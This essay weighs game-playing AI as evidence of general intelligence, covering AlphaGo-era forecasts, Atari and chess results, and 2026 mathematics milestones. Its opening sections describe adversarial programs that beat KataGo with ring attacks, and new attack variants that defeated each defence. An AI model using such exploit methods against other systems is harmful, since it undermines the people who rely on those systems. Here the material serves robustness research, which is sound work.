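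The defences gave some protection. The nine-round program beat all the earlier attackers in its series, and the separately trained attacker hardly ever won once the program searched more. But the nine-round program lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo of 2022, so the protection seems to have weakened its ordinary play. Convolutional networks don't seem to be the cause of the vulnerability, because the transformer program, which won two of three games against professionals, was vulnerable too. Even the original adversary, which had never played a program of that type, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose.

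A mixture of the two network types has done better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that one such network cut ring attacks' success rate from 70% to 24%. It also raised the program's accuracy in predicting the outcome of ladders (the chains of captures that AlphaGo Zero was late to learn) from 59% to 80%. That is a real improvement, but the paper leaves designing other attacks to future work, and KataGo's first patch also looked very good until somebody trained a new attacker against it.

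### Missing understanding, or a blind spot?

KataGo may never have understood when a group of stones is in danger. It may instead have learned a rule of thumb that works for the shapes common in self-play but fails on rings. Tseng and colleagues support this reading, saying that an amateur can defend against these attacks virtually 100% of the time, usually just by capturing the stones inside the ring. The variants that beat each new defence look only subtly different to people and are no harder for them to defend against.

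On the other reading, this is a rare blind spot in a player that gets nearly everything else right. People make exploitable errors too. Many chess beginners lose to the same four-move checkmate, and magicians rely on mistakes that almost every adult makes. The contest was also unfair, because the adversary could play a frozen copy of KataGo as many times as needed. If someone could play Lee Sedol a million times, with his memory wiped after each game, they might find a bizarre way to beat him too.

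Part of the problem may be short look-ahead. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, suggested that some of the newer attacks delay the disaster until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect. The commenter meant the gift and the separately trained attack on the nine-round program, and both get much weaker when their target searches more. The explanation fits the original ring attack less well. In a sample of 25 games lost at the highest search setting, Wang and colleagues found that the fatal mistake came only about eight moves before the capture. Ten million visits could easily cover eight moves if the network directed the search to the right ones, so the network's judgement is probably at fault.

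KataGo and people differ most in how they recover after losing to a trick. A chess beginner who has lost to the four-move checkmate a few times learns to see it coming, even when the queen takes a different route. A Go novice needs only one explanation of the ring trick. KataGo practised on ring positions for almost a year and a half and still lost to a bigger, more oblong ring. That practice made up at most a few tenths of a per cent of its games, so more might have worked, but a person wouldn't have needed more. The error is rare enough in normal play to be fairly called a "blind spot", but missing understanding better explains why it is so hard to remove.

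### Altered rules and displays

Video games are better for studying altered rules because researchers can change one detail and leave the rest alone. Most of this work uses games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. Programs learn these games by trial and error, guided by the score. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 of these games.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested programs and people on variations that make a game easier. The programs did much worse on the easier versions than on the originals, whichever learning algorithm or type of network the researchers tried, but people did not. A lower score on a harder version would prove little, because people's scores drop there too.

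Blüml and colleagues blame shortcuts, meaning that the program relies on something that happens to go along with success in the original game. Similarly, someone who has learned to cross the road by following other pedestrians does fine until the street is empty, even though an empty street should be the easiest to cross.

These results seem more damaging than the KataGo ones, because finding the ring attack took a dedicated adversary and a great deal of computing, whereas here the researchers only had to simplify the game. More training would presumably fix the failure on any particular variation. But Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, and by that definition, needing to retrain for an easier version of a familiar game counts against a system.

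### A new game

Some contests prevent programs from preparing for a particular game. In General Game Playing, a format that Scientific American credits largely to Michael Genesereth of Stanford, programs receive a game's rules in a formal mathematical language only when the contest starts. The programs run on standard laptops. Deep Blue could not have taken part, and AlphaZero's training would barely have begun on such a machine.

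General Video Game AI is a similar project for arcade-style games. *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (2020) reported that most successful entrants relied on tree search. Search suits an unfamiliar game because it needs only a working copy of the game to try moves in. The method is general, but a program that relies on search alone learns nothing from one game that it could use in the next. The same survey described learning any new game quickly and carrying skills from one game to another as unsolved problems.

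DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, is a single neural network that plays Atari games, captions pictures, chats and stacks blocks with a robot arm. This addresses one complaint about AlphaZero, which used a separate network for each of its three games. But Gato learned mainly by imitating recorded examples of hundreds of different tasks, so most of its range came from the variety of its training. That range doesn't show how well Gato would handle a task it wasn't trained on.

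Another route is to have a general system, a language model, produce a narrow player for a game it has only just read about. The model reads the rules and writes a program that simulates the game, and an ordinary tree search uses the simulation to choose moves. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes an experiment by Lehrach and colleagues in which this combination played a set of new board games better than the language model did when it chose moves directly. The paper repeats the result on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four.

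### The argument that AI still can't play unfamiliar games

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues think that all of this falls far short. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, an article from the university's engineering school, summarises their recent paper. They have a different complaint about each of the main approaches:

- Programs that learn by trial and error become experts at the exact situations they trained on. Shifting the colours or positions on the screen can be enough to make them useless.
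- Programs that plan need a fast, accurate simulation to plan with, and most modern video games don't provide one.
- Language models have trained on text, with few records of game positions and the actions people took in them. They also have no good way to build up knowledge over many hours of play.

Giving a language model an unfamiliar game leads to "almost certain failure", according to a passage from the paper quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. Togelius and colleagues propose testing whether a system can play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store after only as much playing time as a human would need. They say nobody is close to this or even seriously trying.

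Some of Togelius and colleagues' evidence is weaker than it sounds. Popular Science mentions a curiosity-driven program that may need four million key presses to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play, while a typical human player learns new mechanics in under ten hours. That gap of roughly four to one is tiny compared with the gap in Go. Human players also bring decades of experience with doors, keys, ladders and falling. Togelius and colleagues acknowledge that good games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". Their test therefore partly measures how much a system already knows about human life.

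*AI GameStore* (2026) deliberately builds the same bias into its definition. It proposes to test machines on a representative sample of all the games people have designed or will design for each other, and to compare them with typical human players given the same playing time. The bias is probably acceptable in a test of whether a machine can do what people do, but not in a test of how well it learns, whatever it starts with.

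Togelius and colleagues also argue that a system that can't handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the real world. This goes too far. As they admit, language models already do a great deal of useful programming. The researchers explain this by comparing programming to a game with clear rules and quick feedback, on which the models have trained extensively. They may be right, but then some very valuable real-world work is like this, and failing at video games predicts little about whether a model can do it. A model can also lose an arcade game just because it takes several seconds to decide on each move.

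Game-playing programs show signs of progress on new games. In 2025 DeepMind presented SIMA 2, which combines an earlier game-playing program with reasoning from DeepMind's Gemini language model and can play some 3D games it wasn't trained on. Transfer to unrelated tasks is further off. Google DeepMind (2026) still describes it as a hope, writing that what its programs do in games "may one day transfer to solving problems in the real world".

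### General systems at familiar games

A language model may have read more about chess than any grandmaster, so chess tests whether broad training produces skill at a specific game. In 2025 Google and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, launched Game Arena, where language models play one another. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* reproduces a launch message saying that the models played games "not very well atm!" OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition. According to organisers quoted by the chess news site Chessdom, the models worked from text alone, with no tools and nothing to check their moves, and played over 40 games per pairing for the main ranking.

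The models have improved since then. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top two places, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 generation, and that their written reasoning referred to pawn structure and king safety. But the ranking comes from models playing each other, so coming first doesn't show that a model plays well.

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues had 13 language models play more than 800 games of chess. None of the models beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. The models were far weaker than a program such as Stockfish, though newer ones may well do better.

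Results from video games are similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a role-playing game from the 1990s, in May 2025. AInauten's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* (2026) calls this a rare exception and notes that the model was far slower than a person, repeatedly made strange mistakes and depended on custom software. According to NYU Tandon, such software typically interprets the state of the game, manages the model's memory and carries out its actions, and performance drops sharply without it. The engineers therefore deserve some of the credit, as they did with Deep Blue.

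Togelius's group has also adapted General Video Game AI for language models. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes games in a simple language, so researchers can quickly produce new ones that models are less likely to have trained on. NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes an interview in which Togelius said of the models in an updated benchmark, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." He finds it odd that a model can write a playable game from a single request but can't play one.

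### When the general system plays worse

When a general system loses to a narrow one at the game the narrow one was built to play, the loss is weak evidence against its general intelligence. If playing chess well is only weak evidence that a program has general intelligence, then playing it badly can't be strong evidence that the program lacks it. Mathematicians lose to pocket calculators at long division, and many capable people play chess badly.

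The way a system loses can still be informative. A person who has read hundreds of chess books and loses to a grandmaster lacks talent or practice. If the same person loses to an opponent who plays random moves, they have some other problem, such as being unable to keep track of where the pieces are. That problem would cause trouble in many tasks besides chess, so it deserves more attention than the rating.

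It also matters whether tools count as part of the system. Game Arena's chess ranking bans them, which makes sense for testing what a model can work out by itself. Outside a tournament, a model that could write a decent chess program or download Stockfish wouldn't need to choose its own moves. The experiments with new board games suggest that models can already do a version of this, and an employer who needed good moves wouldn't care which part of the system found them.

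Rising game scores are hard to interpret. If a language model gets better at chess because its general reasoning has improved, it should also get better at other tasks. If its developers added a lot of chess to its training, they have built in skill at chess specifically, as IBM did, but inside a larger system. The Game Arena ranking can't distinguish between these explanations, but testing the model on a game invented after its training could.

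## What forecasters inferred from AlphaGo, and how the inferences fared

A program that can only play Go could still be a sign that general intelligence is close. In 2016 and 2017, people who agreed that AlphaGo was narrow disagreed about how much it should change their forecasts. We can now check some of what they wrote.

### When a result should change a forecast

A result matters to a forecast to the extent that it is likelier if general AI (a system with general intelligence) is near than if it is far off. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change:

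P(near | result) = P(near) × P(result | near) / [P(near) × P(result | near) + P(far) × P(result | far)]

Suppose that in 2015 a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of general AI within twenty years. The forecaster thinks a program is 90% likely to beat the best Go players soon if general AI is that close, and 60% likely if it isn't. When the program wins, the forecaster's estimate rises from 20% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%.

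Most of the disagreement about AlphaGo is about the 60%. If that number were 30%, the forecast would rise to 43%, and if it were 85%, the forecast would hardly move, ending at 21%. The 90% matters much less, since raising it to 100% would bring the forecast only to 29%.

A surprising result should change the forecast only if its probability depends on whether general AI is near or far. If the forecaster had thought a win only 10% likely in either case, the win would have been surprising, but the forecast would have stayed at 20%. Related results also provide overlapping evidence. Once AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, a win over Lee Sedol became much more likely in either case, so it could add less evidence than the first win did.

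### A sign that time was short?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. When DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, he wrote that, unlike Deep Blue, this was a sign that little time remained.

Yudkowsky based this on AlphaGo's method. Chess-style search had failed at Go, which strong players learn largely by intuition, and the brain's way of learning evidently works for many other things too. If a neural network could learn Go in a similar way, and a single network design could already learn many different Atari games, then researchers might be getting close to algorithms that generalise as the brain's do. He took the result as a hint that human intelligence is less complicated than people assume, but didn't claim that AlphaGo's techniques would be enough for general intelligence.

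In terms of the formula, he thought the win would have been unlikely if general AI were far off. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, disagreed in a thread about Silver and Hassabis's announcement. "His argument proves too much," the commenter wrote. The commenter argued that the same reasoning would have led to false alarms about checkers and chess programs, when people thought search through huge numbers of possibilities was the foundation of intelligence. It would have led to another when Go programs reached a strong amateur level, since amateurs and professionals have the same kind of brain.

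This seems right about the part of the argument that relies on the brain. People use one brain for every task, but that doesn't show that a program that matches them at one task is close to matching them at the rest. Someone else in the thread argued that progress from superhuman vision to superhuman Go suggested that superhuman performance at everything would follow, because the brain uses the same circuitry for all these tasks. The commenter replied that a laptop uses the same circuitry for a spreadsheet and a video game.

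The reply is weaker against the part of the argument about methods. Neural networks had already worked on photographs and Atari games before they worked on Go, whereas Deep Blue's approach had not been tried on anything so different from chess. The commenter answered this with a separate argument, that people can learn from a single example, from vague feedback and in surroundings that keep changing, and that nobody knew how to make neural networks do these things without a lot of engineering for each task.

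Another participant drew a narrower conclusion, that AI could now learn to beat people at any task with enough training data. Someone objected that some tasks may never have enough, because data can go stale. Figures from the 1950s, for example, may be of little use for understanding today's American economy. A third participant thought AlphaGo was a significant engineering step if general AI would need large, fast neural networks, but probably not much help if it would need some undiscovered "master algorithm".

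### How much of the jump was new?

Brundage approached the question from the other end, by working out how much of AlphaGo's strength came from new ideas and how much from resources. He made three adjustments:

- Hardware. On the smallest setup that DeepMind tested, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the established programs Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen.
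- Data. Nobody yet knew how well the program would do without human games.
- Effort. Compared with DeepMind's large team, Facebook had only one or two people on its program, which had still improved by two or three amateur ranks within a few months.

He concluded that people should be slightly less impressed, because a Go program with so much talent and computing power behind it was fairly likely to succeed even if general AI was far away. The 60% in the example should therefore be higher.

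But Brundage also thought the result showed that the same methods kept improving with more hardware and data, and had no obvious reason to stop at human level. In Atari games, programs had been roughly as good as people only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, and by 2016 their average score was about six times the human one. He asked whether anyone should be surprised if Google soon announced an assistant that was very good with language, trained partly on the company's huge datasets, and said the question was difficult to answer.

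### Who was surprised?

Many people repeated that experts had expected the win to take another decade. Some experts had, but others were close:

| Forecaster | Year | Time until programs beat the best players | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of Deep Blue | 2007 | About ten years | 2017 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | Four years | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | 2014 | Maybe ten years | 2024 |
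| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 2014 | About a decade, at the recent rate | 2024 |
| Michael Bowling, who built a champion poker program | 2015 | Five years at most | 2020 or earlier |

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Coulom's forecast got the most attention, though he had said when giving it that he didn't like to make predictions. Brundage reports the forecasts by Yamashita and Bowling. He knew of no rigorous survey of experts and suspected that people were picking the quotations that made the win look most sudden.

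Brundage takes Yamashita's extrapolation of the trend in programs' ratings as support for the general finding that simple models predict better than gut feelings, but Go also supplies a counterexample. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, a message to a mailing list for Go programmers, Hearn discussed an extrapolation under which a program would need 32 more years to beat a professional in an even game, assuming that the search technique did not improve. Hearn found this surprisingly long and thought that ten years seemed intuitively reasonable, which turned out to be more accurate. An extrapolation depends on its assumptions about what will stay the same, and DeepMind changed the technique, the hardware and the size of the team all at once.

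Go programs had made plenty of visible progress before AlphaGo. *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, a mailing list message from February 2012, describes computer scientist John Tromp's $1,000 bet that he could beat a computer. He won 4–0 against one program in 2010, but lost a rematch against Zen19 3–1 in January 2012. Zen19 had risen from first to fifth dan on a public server in about three years. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. The last part, from strong amateur to champion, went quickly.

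Forecasters were surprised by the announcement in January, but not especially by the result of the Lee Sedol match. The day before the match began, the public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 65% and a 64% chance of winning. Brundage had extrapolated from the relationship between AlphaGo's hardware and its rating, and found that more computing time alone might bring it up to Lee's level.

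Yudkowsky later recalled that "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on forecasting sites, had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance. When someone pointed out the recorded numbers, he replied that those came from all users and he had meant only the best ones. Whoever is right, part of his case depended on how surprising AlphaGo was, and the surviving records make it look less surprising than he remembered.

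### One tool or many?

Yudkowsky had also been arguing since 2008 with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might be enough to cause it. Hanson expected many companies to progress gradually and trade specialised parts with each other.

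Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that the Lee Sedol match supported his own position. He wrote that DeepMind had jumped ahead of everyone else with one big insight, apparently without help from the companies that sold Go programs, and that AlphaGo had taken five months to go from beating the European champion to beating one of the best players in the world. He also argued that human-level ability is a narrow range that programs pass through quickly, and that professionals who thought they saw mistakes in AlphaGo's play were probably wrong.

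Yudkowsky wrote that after the second game. When Lee won the fourth, he added a note saying AlphaGo's loss had partly invalidated the piece. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that people might be able to find and exploit flaws in such programs for longer than he had expected. The attacks on KataGo, more than six years later, support this correction.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, gave Yudkowsky a stronger example. He pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and ended up with a better player. Such accumulated knowledge was supposed to stop any one project from getting far ahead of the others. The program was also simpler than its predecessors, although Hanson had doubted that overall design mattered much. In two years, Go programs had gone from posing no serious threat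 to professionals to being far better than all of them.

In the same piece, Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against such fast progress. He concluded that reality was even further from Hanson's view than he was. That could be true, but his failure to predict AlphaGo limits how much it can support his own view. By the rule above, a result supports a theory that made it likely, and his bet shows that he thought this result unlikely. He can only argue that it was less likely still on Hanson's view.

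Hanson replied that this wasn't what they had disagreed about. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that give superhuman performance on particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was an impressive new one. But most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and finding one more tool is little evidence of how many are still missing. He thought progress, averaged over everything people do, had been slow enough for human-level AI to be centuries away.

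He was right that a single tool is weak evidence, but his argument needs some limit. Somebody who never counts a new tool as evidence that the set is nearly complete would get no warning before the last one. In the discussion that followed, one participant suggested that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would count as evidence.

### The route that general systems took

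General-purpose systems did follow AlphaGo, but they grew out of text prediction. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous amount of human writing. Almost all of these models use a network design called the transformer. Patel (2026) mentions in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that its inventors were trying to beat the best translation programs of the time, and that the design later turned out to be good at much more than translation.

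Developers then added reinforcement learning, the type of training that AlphaGo used, which strengthens whatever leads to success. Wiblin explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a language model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. Developers worked out the technique on school mathematics and simple coding, but as Patel points out, the resulting "reasoning models" are now useful in many other fields. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 40 tests, has risen two to three times faster since reasoning models arrived in September 2024.

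This makes it easier to judge the claims from 2016 and 2017.

Yudkowsky was right that neural networks would generalise much further than the sceptics expected. The participant who said that AlphaGo would matter if general AI needed large, fast neural networks also identified the right question. Brundage's point about scale has held up very well. Wiblin says the best explanation for why AI agents suddenly became useful in late 2025 is still that more data, computing power and reinforcement learning worked again. Even the language assistant Brundage described arrived, although a general system took several more years and a different starting point.

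The LessWrong commenter's list of missing abilities was good. Wiblin still names learning from few examples and coping with very unfamiliar situations as abilities that current models may lack. But the models became extremely useful anyway, so these abilities were a poor guide to when progress would come.

AlphaGo Zero has been misleading in one respect, because it made human knowledge seem dispensable. General systems start by learning from more human writing than any person could read in a lifetime. Like the original AlphaGo, they first imitate people and then improve by practice. A Go program can do without human games because the rules fully describe its world, but nobody has such a set of rules for medicine or office politics.

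Yudkowsky's claim that one company would leap far ahead looks doubtful too. In mathematics, where progress has been fastest, OpenAI and Anthropic produced major results within months of each other, and Google soon followed. His claim that the range of human ability is narrow has held up better. In 2024 models could barely solve high school competition problems, and by late 2026 they had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

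The evidence mostly counts against Hanson. One kind of network, trained in two or three stages, now does a range of work that he expected to need a great many separate tools. But the details he stressed do matter. Patel describes a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, comparing public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in text prediction than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better artificial examples. Such gradual, cumulative work doesn't look much like a single deep insight.

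None of this shows that AlphaGo was strong evidence in 2016. Two people could have given it the same weight, one expecting Go-style self-play to lead to general AI and the other expecting no progress toward it for a century, and both would have been wrong.

### The 2026 results in mathematics

AI's results in mathematics have now started a similar argument. The Understanding AI article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* covers the first of these results. In May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In July an Anthropic model, Claude Fable, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. OpenAI then announced solutions to ten more major problems.

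Bigger results followed in the autumn. On 8 September, according to the references in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that many people considered the most important open problem in mathematics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

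Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, changed his forecast because of results like these. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview from June 2026, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be a general intelligence. Sanderson expected the gold medal to be one more benchmark, and he was proved right when models reached that level in 2025.

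Patel's new argument is better than that one, because it doesn't assume that mathematics requires general intelligence. He calls GPT-6, OpenAI's model, a narrow intelligence that can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. His argument runs like this:

1. AI has become extremely good at well-defined problems with answers that a computer can check.
2. A lot of AI research consists of such problems. A lab can measure whether a new training recipe produces a better model, and doesn't need to understand why.
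3. So AI will soon be as good as the best people at AI research.
4. Automated research will then squeeze several years of progress into one, and the resulting systems will be good at the other things too.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI can prove theorems but has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. He adds that the ability matters less in AI research, where people want things that work and have managed without much new theory. One of his examples is the transformer. Sholto Douglas, a researcher he knows, thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

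The second step looks weakest. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, says that the hard part of AI research is choosing what to measure, because a system can raise a badly chosen score without getting better at what anyone cares about. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters a new video game. Those measures are sensible, but it is less clear that raising a model's scores on them would produce, say, a good manager.

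In other sciences, checking can take much longer. Patel's *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview with the mathematician, discusses Copernicus, whose model of the planets circling the Sun made worse predictions than the ancient model it eventually replaced. A system trained on short-term accuracy would have rejected Copernicus's model. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* distinguishes fields that rely on deduction, such as mathematics and theoretical computer science, from those that have to wait for experiments. AI research is somewhere in between, because its experiments run on computers but the large ones are slow and expensive.

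### Is mathematics better evidence than Go?

Formal proofs share the features of Go that make success less informative about general intelligence. Wiblin, writing before the biggest results, therefore treated the unit distance proof as ambiguous evidence. He already assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, and he paid more attention to messy jobs. In one experiment, an AI running a café in Stockholm hired staff and got the electricity connected. But it also ordered 120 eggs it had no way to cook, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

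Someone who expected what Wiblin did should barely change their forecast after the Riemann hypothesis, because they thought that result likely whether general AI was near or far. But in July Wiblin was surprised by how little AI had done in mathematics, and wrote that the renaissance he once expected hadn't come. It then came within months, and that speed is some evidence about how near general AI is, even for people who always expected AI to succeed in mathematics.

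There are also two good reasons to treat mathematics as stronger evidence than Go. First, the system was more general. AlphaGo could only play Go, but the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was an ordinary language model with no special training for mathematics, and it reasoned in ordinary text without mathematical software. It found a technique in a distant branch of mathematics and worked through a long, tedious argument that had deterred at least one human mathematician. Second, the problem was famous and still open, so the model can't have practised on the answer. A narrow program could hardly have done this, which makes the result less likely if general AI is far off.

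The other reason is that mathematics is much closer than Go to the work of improving AI. AlphaGo couldn't do any of the research needed to build a more general system. If skill at well-defined technical problems carries over to that research, even a system with large gaps in its abilities could speed up the work of filling them. Progress in mathematics would then help predict when general AI will arrive, even if it isn't a test of general intelligence.

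Wiblin says that four years after ChatGPT, outsiders still have very little idea how much training a model on problems a computer can check improves it at tasks a computer can't check. If it helps a lot, more of the same training might be enough to reach general intelligence. If not, models could become brilliant at mathematics and coding but stay mediocre at running a business.

### Measuring the thing itself

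The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also shortened its timelines in November, but mathematics wasn't the main reason. In August, after the first mathematical results, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported almost no change. Its forecasts relied on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected an AI better than any team of human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

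The biggest influence on them was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

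This is more relevant than Go or mathematics, because it measures the process forecasters are trying to predict. But outsiders can't check most of it. METR says that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR estimates a speedup of between 1.3 and 3 times.

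Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) thinks people were changing their minds later than they should have. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what the companies had already said about their own speed. He puts the chance of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 at a little under 50%.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects a longer wait. His median date for full automation is 2040, he says in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off an explosion of progress over the next three years by improving its own software on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

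More theorems won't settle this, because both of them can accept every theorem and still disagree about the feedback. In Wiblin's example of how the feedback could disappoint, Anthropic replaces all its staff with AI but research only goes twice as fast, because it still has to wait for computers to finish the experiments. A better test would be whether AI companies keep speeding up without their chip supply growing any faster.

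Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam. Togelius and colleagues propose a similar test that, unlike Erdil's prediction, limits playing time.

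## Why planning, world modelling and reflection were picked out

Anyone who thinks a win at Go is weak evidence of general intelligence has to say what would be better evidence. One approach is to test machines on abilities that Go barely requires. One list of such abilities, proposed as requirements for human-level AI, includes planning, modelling the environment and self-reflection.

Nobody seems to have proposed exactly these three abilities as a set, though discussions around the time of AlphaGo mention some of them alongside other things. Grace (2016), in *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI*, reports that Bach, a cognitive scientist, thought researchers still had to understand mental representations and the overall architecture of a mind. He guessed that 12 to 200 principles remained to be understood, each comparable to backpropagation, the method neural networks use to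 learn from their errors. In *[Link] AlphaGo* (2016), the LessWrong thread about the win over Fan Hui, a commenter thought AI might need something like regret, the ability to look back and conclude "I should be more careful in these kinds of situations". AlphaGo's self-play training, by contrast, gave every move in a game the same credit or blame for the result.

The grouping of planning, world modelling and reflection combines ideas from several sources, so no one person can be credited with it. The most similar groupings come from people who were trying to design a mind rather than forecast one.

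### Relatives of the trio

The nearest match is almost two decades older than AlphaGo. Sloman (1998), in *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management*, considered what an agent with several changing motives would need in a world it could only partly predict. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, combined three kinds of mechanism. Kennedy (2008), in *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation*, describes them as layers:

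- The reactive layer responds quickly to events, with very little thought.
- The deliberative layer uses its knowledge of the environment to reason about hypothetical situations and plan ahead.
- The meta-management layer evaluates the deliberative layer and interrupts it if necessary, for example when it is getting nowhere.

Planning and world modelling belong to the deliberative layer, and reflection belongs to the layer above it, meta-management. Kennedy illustrates the difference with toy blocks. The deliberative layer might predict that putting the red block on the blue one will cover the top of the blue one. The meta-management layer might predict that the system, which has little knowledge of blocks, is about to get confused.

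Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, gives an engineering reason for the extra layer. A single controller that handles every situation would be very complicated. It is often simpler to build a controller for ordinary situations and add a mechanism that monitors and adjusts it. This doesn't require consciousness, a concept Sloman finds too muddled to use as a requirement for AI. Introspection can also be wrong, because it is a kind of perception and is as fallible as any other.

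Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had a similar idea. In *The Society of Mind* (1980s), he described an "A-brain" that deals with the outside world and a "B-brain" that deals only with the A-brain. The B-brain could be useful without understanding the A-brain's work, since it could still notice that the A-brain kept repeating itself. In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Minsky expanded this to six levels, three of which involve reflection: on one's recent decisions, on oneself as a thinker, and on how one measures up to one's ideals.

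The B-brain may itself need a monitor, which may need another, and so on. Sloman accepts that there could in principle be any number of layers, with practical limits. Kennedy avoids this endless series by having two monitors watch each other as well as the system below them.

A better-known scheme from 2016 is less useful here. Arend Hintze of Michigan State University, who works on evolving digital brains, had reacted to AlphaGo in The Conversation by calling it a marvellous technical feat but not a big step toward thinking machines. In November of that year, Robohub's *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016) republished an article in which he sorted AI into four types:

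1. Reactive machines respond only to the present situation.
2. Machines with limited memory also use the recent past, as a self-driving car does when it tracks the speed of other cars.
3. Machines with a theory of mind understand that others have thoughts and feelings.
4. Self-aware machines form representations of themselves.

Hintze puts Deep Blue and AlphaGo in the bottom group, but by his own description, Deep Blue predicts which moves might come next, which counts as deliberation in Sloman's scheme. Hintze's types differ mainly in what a machine represents, and none of them corresponds to planning. He also equates self-awareness with consciousness, which makes the top group very hard to test. But he does single out understanding other people, which the trio includes in world modelling. Other people are part of the environment, so it can go there, but predicting a colleague's reaction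 is very different from predicting where a ball will land.

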